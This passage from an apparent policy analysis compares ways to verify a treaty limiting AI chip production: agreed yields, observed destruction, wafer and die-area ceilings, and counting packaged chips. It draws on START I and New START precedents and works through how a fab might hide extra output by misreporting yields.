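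The protocol's definition of consumption (production plus imports minus exports) might also be worth adopting. It would count dies bought abroad, such as those Huawei obtained from TSMC, against the importing state's cap.

As yields improve, the fab has fewer dies to destroy and must start fewer wafers. Observed destruction therefore has the same weakness as any good-area cap, because it leaves idle machines that a state could restart after withdrawing.

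### One ceiling on wafers and another on area

Nuclear treaties have often limited the same forces in several ways at once. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, by its counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) lists three limits in its successor: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired in February, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits on these weapons.

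A chip treaty could allow each state 6,000 wafer starts and 100 m² of good die area a month. Which ceiling a fab reaches first depends on its yield. The two meet where 6,000 wafers produce exactly 100 m²:

1,000,000 cm² / (6,000 × 532 cm²) ≈ 31 percent

| Defect density | Die yield | Wafer starts allowed | Good die area | Ceiling that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 per cm² | 18% | 6,000 | 57 m² | wafers |
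| 0.22 per cm² | 23% | 6,000 | 74 m² | wafers |
| 0.18 per cm² | 30% | 6,000 | 96 m² | wafers |
| 0.14 per cm² | 39% | 4,800 | 100 m² | area |
| 0.10 per cm² | 51% | 3,700 | 100 m² | area |

The wafer ceiling limits how much a fab can gain by lying about its dies. Under a good-area cap alone, if the cleaner fab could process 10,600 wafers a month and convinced inspectors that its yield was 18 percent, it could make 290 m² of good dies and declare only 100 m². Adding a ceiling of 6,000 wafers would limit its real output to 164 m², even if inspectors believed every false test result. The area ceiling stops a fab with rising yields from tripling its output on the same number of wafers.

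The weaker fab's operator would object to getting little more than half as much good die area as the cleaner fab. Negotiators could start the weaker fab's ceiling at 10,600 wafers and lower it on a fixed schedule as its yield was expected to rise. START I used a similar timetable, reducing its limit on missiles and bombers in three steps over seven years, from 2,100 to 1,900 to 1,600. But a fab that improved more slowly than expected would lose output. If its yield were still 18 percent when the ceiling reached 6,200 wafers, it could make only 59 m² of good dies.

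A limit on wafer starts leaves spare machines in place. New START counted empty missile launchers, such as the 24 tubes of a Trident submarine in a long overhaul, toward its limit of 800. A chip treaty could similarly limit the number of wafers that a fab's machines can process. If that limit were 6,000 a month, the cleaner fab could increase its output from 100 to 164 m² after withdrawal from the treaty, instead of to 290 m².

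START I also set sublimits within its overall limits. For instance, no more than 4,900 of the 6,000 warheads could be on ballistic missiles. A chip treaty could set a ceiling for all advanced wafers and a lower one for those that carry AI dies, which would stop a state from switching a production line from phone chips to AI chips. Inspectors would have to distinguish wafers that carry AI dies from other advanced wafers. New START avoided a comparable problem by counting conventional warheads on ballistic missiles as nuclear, and Pifer thinks that distinguishing them would have required far more intrusive inspections. Negotiators could count every die above 300 mm² as an AI die, though this would include some server processors. Designers might also respond by building AI chips from several 290 mm² dies.

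Capping both wafer starts and good die area would require inspectors to count wafers and check test results. The fab would reveal as much about its yield as it would under a cap on good die area alone.

### Counting packaged chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues would count finished chips. Each high-performance chip would receive a cryptographic identifier when it was made, and a central registry would record its owner and location. Auditors would check production records the way drug regulators inspect pharmaceutical plants. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also suggests inspecting fabs to confirm that they don't exceed a maximum number of chips, but it doesn't describe checking chip counts against wafer counts.

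Finished packages are the easiest AI hardware to count because they are large and expensive, and can carry serial numbers. There are also few places to inspect outside China. Koopmanschap and Barten find that no other company can match TSMC's scale or yield in the advanced packaging that leading AI chips use. The company reveals how many chips it makes, but investors can often estimate that number anyway. Inspectors who also saw the wafer records could work out the number of chips per wafer, which is a rough guide to yield.

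The cross-check is only as accurate as the inspectors' estimate of yield. At a yield of 20 percent, 7,000 wafers a month give 112,000 good Ascend 910C dies. If three-quarters of the packages work, those dies make 42,000 chips a month. A fab with a monthly quota of 42,000 chips and a true yield of 40 percent could fill its quota and store another 112,000 good dies. Inspectors who believed that the yield was 20 percent would find nothing wrong with its wafer records.

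After a year the fab would have 1.3 million dies in storage, enough for about 504,000 chips, as many as the quota allowed that year. Packaging them would take memory and time, but no further work by the fab. Rising yields make this worse, because the die bank grows faster while the number of finished chips stays within the quota.

Better records would close part of the gap. Scher and Thiergart describe a chain of custody in which firms document every transfer and period of storage for AI chip components. These records would include die banks that the fab declared, but not good dies that it had recorded as failures. Partly faulty dies that a fab might sell later would also remain uncounted.

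START I counted the first stage of a missile stored in pieces as a whole missile. A chip treaty could similarly count each stored logic die as half of a two-die chip, whether or not the owner had memory for it. That would bring declared die banks under the quota, but inspectors would have to establish how many of the stored dies were good, which counting packages was supposed to avoid.

### Comparing the four rules

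| Rule | Access needed | Secrets exposed | Main way to cheat | When yields improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed yield | wafer counts and occasional yield checks | approximate yield | perform badly during checks | output exceeds the count until the next revision |
| Observed destruction | wafer counts and all rejected dies | average yield | destroy worthless silicon in place of good dies | wafer starts must fall |
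| Two ceilings | wafer counts and die tests | yield and some test data | fail good dies, up to the wafer ceiling | the area ceiling takes over from the wafer ceiling |
| Packaged chips | packaging plants and wafer records | chips per wafer | store good dies | uncounted dies build up faster |

States could start with one counting rule and change it later. Russia and the United States switched from counting assigned warhead numbers to counting actual ones after about 15 years of START I. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A chip treaty could start with agreed yields, which need the least access to dies, and introduce observed destruction once fabs were used to inspectors. But agreed yields are least accurate on new lines, where yields can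 double in a year, and SMIC's N+3 line would probably still be new when such a treaty began.
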